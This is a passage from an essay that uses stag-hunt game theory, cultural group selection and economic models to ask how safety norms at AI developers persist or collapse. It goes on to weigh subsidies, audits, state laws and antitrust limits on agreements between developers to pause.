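The same incentives can support either a norm of reporting flaws or a norm of keeping quiet about them, because the result of reporting depends on how colleagues respond. To delay a launch, a researcher needs colleagues who will rerun her tests and support her. If most of them do, the flaw gets fixed and she earns respect, but if none do, she loses a weekend and her manager's goodwill. A careful researcher who moves to a careless developer may therefore soon stop reporting flaws, even if her pay and instructions stay the same.

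Suppose safe conduct pays 5x, where x is the share of other people who act safely, and unsafe conduct always pays 2:

| Share of others who are safe (x) | Safe conduct pays | Unsafe conduct pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |

Safe conduct has the higher payoff when x is above 0.4, so everyone eventually adopts it if x starts above that level and abandons it if x starts below. Both outcomes are stable because switching alone lowers a person's payoff, from 5 to 2 for someone who turns unsafe among safe colleagues and from 2 to 0 for someone who turns safe among unsafe ones. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

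In the public goods game among ten teams, a team was 0.7 better off being careless than careful, regardless of how many others were careful, so only carelessness was stable. In the stag hunt, players need a reason to expect that others will be safe, but once everyone is safe, no player gains by becoming careless.

### Competition between groups with different norms

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, argued in 1990 that competition between groups can select among stable norms. Within each group, people do best by following the local norm, so free riders don't undermine a good one. Newcomers conform for the same reason, which keeps the groups different. If groups with one norm grow faster or break up less often, that norm spreads. Boyd and Richerson found that this can happen even when groups are large and people often move between them, as long as newcomers adapt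 quickly and each new group draws its members mainly from a single existing group.

This removes a problem that staff turnover caused earlier. At a developer whose headcount grows by half each year while a fifth of existing staff leave, those who were there a year ago make up 53 percent of the workforce. If all of them are safe, x is above 0.4, so the newcomers become safe too and the norm can outlast the people who started it. But if newcomers kept their old habits for two years, the original staff would by then make up only 28 percent of the workforce, and the norm would collapse.

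Suppose one developer is entirely safe and another of the same size is entirely unsafe. If payoffs translate directly into growth, the safe one grows by 5 percent a year and the unsafe one by 2 percent. After ten years, the safe developer employs 57 percent of all staff. Its share never falls back, unlike the share of careful teams at developers A and B, but it takes about 76 years to reach 90 percent.

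A norm can spread without being good for the public. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, quotes a later paper by Boyd and Richerson on a behaviour, X, that a group enforces by punishment: "It is irrelevant whether X benefits the group or is socially destructive." If colleagues shun anyone who delays a launch, and being shunned is worse for staff than hiding a flaw, they will hide flaws. Competition between developers would remove this norm only if it slowed the growth of the developers that had it.

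### Which groups could compete

Developers fit the argument best because their staff work together every day, can reward or shun each other, and share in the developer's success. However, there are few frontier developers, and their growth depends on many things besides their staff's norms.

Selection could also act among jurisdictions, such as US states. States introduced 1,134 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 131, by an industry group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Selection among state laws would work mainly through imitation, as it would among countries. It would also require the laws to differ, and Congress may remove those differences. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November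 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would allow more protective state laws, so states could still differ above the federal minimum.

Even if states' laws differ, states may not copy the ones that work. *Source-sink cooperation dynamics constrain institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2021) models groups of 20 people who can give up some of their own benefits to maintain an institution that encourages cooperation. Groups imitate the institutions of successful groups. But cooperative behaviour also spreads to groups without an institution, which then prosper without the burden of maintaining one. The more easily cooperation spreads between groups, the fewer groups keep their institutions. The paper gives the real example of small towns in Maine that relaxed food-safety rules while their residents still ate mostly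 food from regulated producers.

AI laws seem especially exposed to this problem. If a developer changes its model to comply with Californian law and sells the same model everywhere, a state with no AI law gets much of the same protection. Anyone comparing the two states would conclude that California's law achieves little.

When a whole industry follows one norm, there is no rival group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly working on an industry standards body (Business Today, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*). If every frontier developer adopted its standards, competition between groups could not explain why the standards lasted or replace them if they were bad. Developers in another country might follow different standards, but the competing groups would then be national industries.

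### How economists choose between norms

Economists have their own theories of which stable norm prevails. In 1993 Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, published models in which people usually choose the best option given how others have behaved, but occasionally choose something else by mistake. Enough mistakes at once can move a population from one stable norm to another. In the very long run, the population spends nearly all its time at the norm that takes more mistakes to leave.

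In the example, more than 60 percent of people would have to turn unsafe by mistake to end the safe norm, while just over 40 percent would have to turn safe to end the unsafe one. The economists' models therefore predict safe conduct in the long run, and competition between groups also favours it. Suppose instead that the payoff from unsafe conduct is 3 rather than 2. Everyone is still better off if all are safe, but the threshold rises to 0.6, so the safe norm becomes easier to end than the unsafe one. Young's theory then predicts unsafe conduct in the long run, whereas Boyd and Richerson's predicts safe conduct if groups whose members earn 5 outgrow those whose members earn 3.

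This is a real difference in prediction, although economists have narrowed it. Jeffrey Ely later showed that if people can also choose where to live, the norm that leaves its followers better off tends to prevail, because people move to places that already have it. Multilevel selection still adds a role for the growth and failure of whole groups, which none of these economic models relies on.

Chance can also change a norm much sooner in a small population than in a large one. If each of five developers has a 5 percent chance each year of trying safe conduct by mistake, at least two will do so in the same year about once every 44 years, which could be enough to make the rest switch. If each of 100 employees has the same chance, the probability that 40 of them do so in one year is less than one in a trillion trillion. A staff norm is therefore much more likely to change because managers intervene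 or an accident alarms everyone at once than by chance.

### Evidence on competition and cooperative norms

Smith considers it almost undeniable that some cultural groups have expanded at the expense of others, as when farming societies displaced many hunter-gatherers. He doubts the usual explanations that groups keep their norms because people conform to the majority or because they punish rule-breakers for its own sake. In the experiments he reviews, people tended to copy whoever earned the most, which often reduced cooperation because the highest earners were the most selfish. People punished others mainly when doing so was likely to benefit them later.

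These findings barely weaken the stag hunt argument, in which self-interest alone keeps people acting safely. Smith's evidence that groups redesign their own norms weakens it more. In the 1970s, overfishing threatened the Turkish village of Alanya. After a decade of trial and error, the villagers settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect. They didn't need to be outcompeted by a rival village or to copy one. Managers of AI developers can likewise change their safety norms before selection does.

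Replacing whole groups is also slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how long a cultural trait would take to spread this way. Smith gives their figure as more than 500 years. Companies fail more often than tribes do, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI developers. Practices can also spread faster if people copy successful groups or move to them. But Smith points out that these people are choosing what they expect to benefit them, which is also how an economist would explain it.

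The closest evidence on firms comes from a 2018 paper by Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele. They found that people trusted others more if they worked in more competitive industries or lived in states where competition had increased. People who moved to a more competitive industry became more trusting, as did participants in a laboratory experiment when placed in groups that faced stronger competition. Because individuals' trust changed, the results can't be due only to trusting people choosing competitive industries.

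The paper presents this as support for cultural group selection. The evidence suggests that competition between firms can encourage cooperation within them, but it doesn't show that firms with trusting staff replaced others. People may simply cooperate more when their group has a rival. Smith cites experiments in which people adjusted their cooperation depending on whether they were competing within or between groups, even though they could not learn from one another. Trust among a developer's staff, like loyalty to the developer, also doesn't necessarily make its AI safer.

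### What remains when a measure ends

A temporary measure can have permanent effects if two norms are stable. Suppose five developers play the stag hunt, perhaps because customers value a safety certificate only if several developers use it, and all are currently unsafe. A charge of 1 on unsafe conduct would lower the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2, but no developer would move, because none of the others is safe. A charge of just over 2 would make all five safe, and they would stay safe after the government abolished it.

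A subsidy could be smaller. If the government persuades two developers to become safe together, each has one safe rival out of four and earns 1.25, so a payment of just over 0.75 to each is enough. Half of the other three developers' rivals are now safe, so each of the three can earn 2.5 by joining and does so without payment. The subsidy can then stop, and the five developers' combined payoff has risen from 10 to 25. But if the first two don't trust each other to take part, each will want a payment of just over 2.

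The measure that cost a developer 10 and returned 5 to it was different. No temporary payment could make it worth continuing, so a subsidy or charge would have to be permanent. The two accounts predict the following after a measure ends:

| Measure | Externality account, one stable norm | Externality account, two stable norms | Multilevel selection, if unsafe conduct still pays more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
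| Charge or subsidy | Unsafe conduct returns at once | Safe conduct continues if it has passed the threshold | Unsafe conduct returns gradually, soonest where staff turnover is high |
| Mandatory audits | Developers stop them | Audits continue if customers expect them from everyone | Audits last longest where they have become routine |
| Support for cautious developers | Recipients drop practices that don't pay | Safe conduct continues if enough rivals have joined | Careful practices keep their larger share of the industry until habits fade or rivals catch up |

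Safe conduct that outlasts a subsidy doesn't by itself favour multilevel selection, because economics also predicts it when two norms are stable. Whether and how the conduct declines is more informative. A norm above its threshold shouldn't decline at all, while an inherited habit that is no longer profitable should fade as the people who had it leave.

A weak audit requirement may not lead to a strong one. In some of Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues' simulations, about 20 percent of groups had no institution and 25 percent had a fairly strong one, with very few in between. Weak institutions cost more money than the cooperation they sustained was worth. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also warn that people may stop doing what a rule requires once enforcement ends. The simulations don't represent AI audits, but they are a reason to check whether a light audit changes conduct before relying on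 it as a first step.

Support for cautious developers, such as government contracts or free computing time, is the measure that most clearly depends on selection, because it can work just by making them larger. But growth can destroy their safety norms. If a developer triples its staff in a year, its existing employees become a third of the workforce, which is below the threshold of 0.4. If the recruits arrive with unsafe habits, the whole developer may become unsafe. A government could reduce this risk by spreading the support over several years.

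### Proposals from evolutionary writers

Van den Bergh and Gowdy argue that standard remedies for collective action problems assume that people are purely self-interested, and may fail where group norms influence what people want. They cite the economist Samuel Bowles, so the objection was already familiar within economics. In a well-known example, reported by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

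A small charge on unsafe AI development could likewise weaken a working norm if managers saw the charge as the price of permission. That is a good reason to test a charge before imposing it everywhere. But this effect doesn't require selection between groups, and economists can model it by letting a charge change people's preferences.

Harré makes more specific proposals. He takes several from the economist Daron Acemoglu, including equal taxation of labour and capital, public subsidies for AI that complements workers, and independent audits. He also mentions liability rules and government purchasing that favours AI that complements workers. These proposals could all come from standard economics, and Harré describes his recommendations as "not very different to those that have been implemented previously" to avoid negative externalities.

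His most evolutionary proposal is for overlapping jurisdictions to try different rules and compare the results. He expects them to learn faster which rules suit local conditions, and expects any one interest to have a harder time controlling all the jurisdictions. One of his examples is the Maine lobster fishery, where groups of fishermen defend informal territories. They first warn intruders, then interfere with their traps, and may eventually exclude them from the fishery.

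Americans have described the states as laboratories for policy since the 1930s, so the idea isn't new either. It works best when a bad rule mainly harms the people who adopted it, as when a harbour manages its lobsters badly and its own fishermen lose most. But if a state allows a dangerous model that causes a catastrophe, the damage won't stop at its border, and there may be nobody able to copy the better rule afterwards.

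Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues recommend pilot programmes that spread a behaviour together with the institution supporting it. For AI, a government might pay for outside evaluators at one developer, then help other developers adopt both the evaluators and the working habits that make them useful. They also suggest that trade unions might last longer if only members received the benefits they negotiate. Similarly, developers that accept evaluators could share new safety tests only with each other. Economists already study benefits that a group can withhold from outsiders, which they call club goods. Withholding a test for biological-weapons risk would strengthen the club but leave the public less safe.

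### Agreements and antitrust law

Developers might also cross the threshold by agreeing to act safely together. In the stag hunt, nobody would then gain by breaking the agreement, so no court would need to enforce it. But if a developer always does better by acting unsafely, only a binding contract can hold developers to their promises.

American antitrust law restricts both kinds of agreement. Courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses four ways in which developers might pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

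| Kind of pause | What developers do | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreed | They sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | Considerable |
| Through a shared auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, but lower if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
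| Required by law | Each obeys the law | None from complying |

In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The consumers claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public support for slowing down doesn't by itself prove an agreement.

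Sharing information about dangers is legally safer for AI developers than agreeing on the pace of development. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to protect some cooperation by law. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the proposal covers information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems and Chinese attempts to steal data. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's current talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. But those talks appear to concern safety cooperation more than a general slowdown, which would be harder to defend. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover an agreement on pace.

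Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced that developers need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. His concern is reasonable, because established developers could use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether existing law was sufficient.

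The legal obstacle is smallest where two norms are stable. One developer can announce a safety practice, a second can independently decide that following is now in its interest, and the rest may join without any contract. Where unsafe conduct is always in each developer's interest, developers would need either a law or a binding agreement, which carries considerable legal risk.
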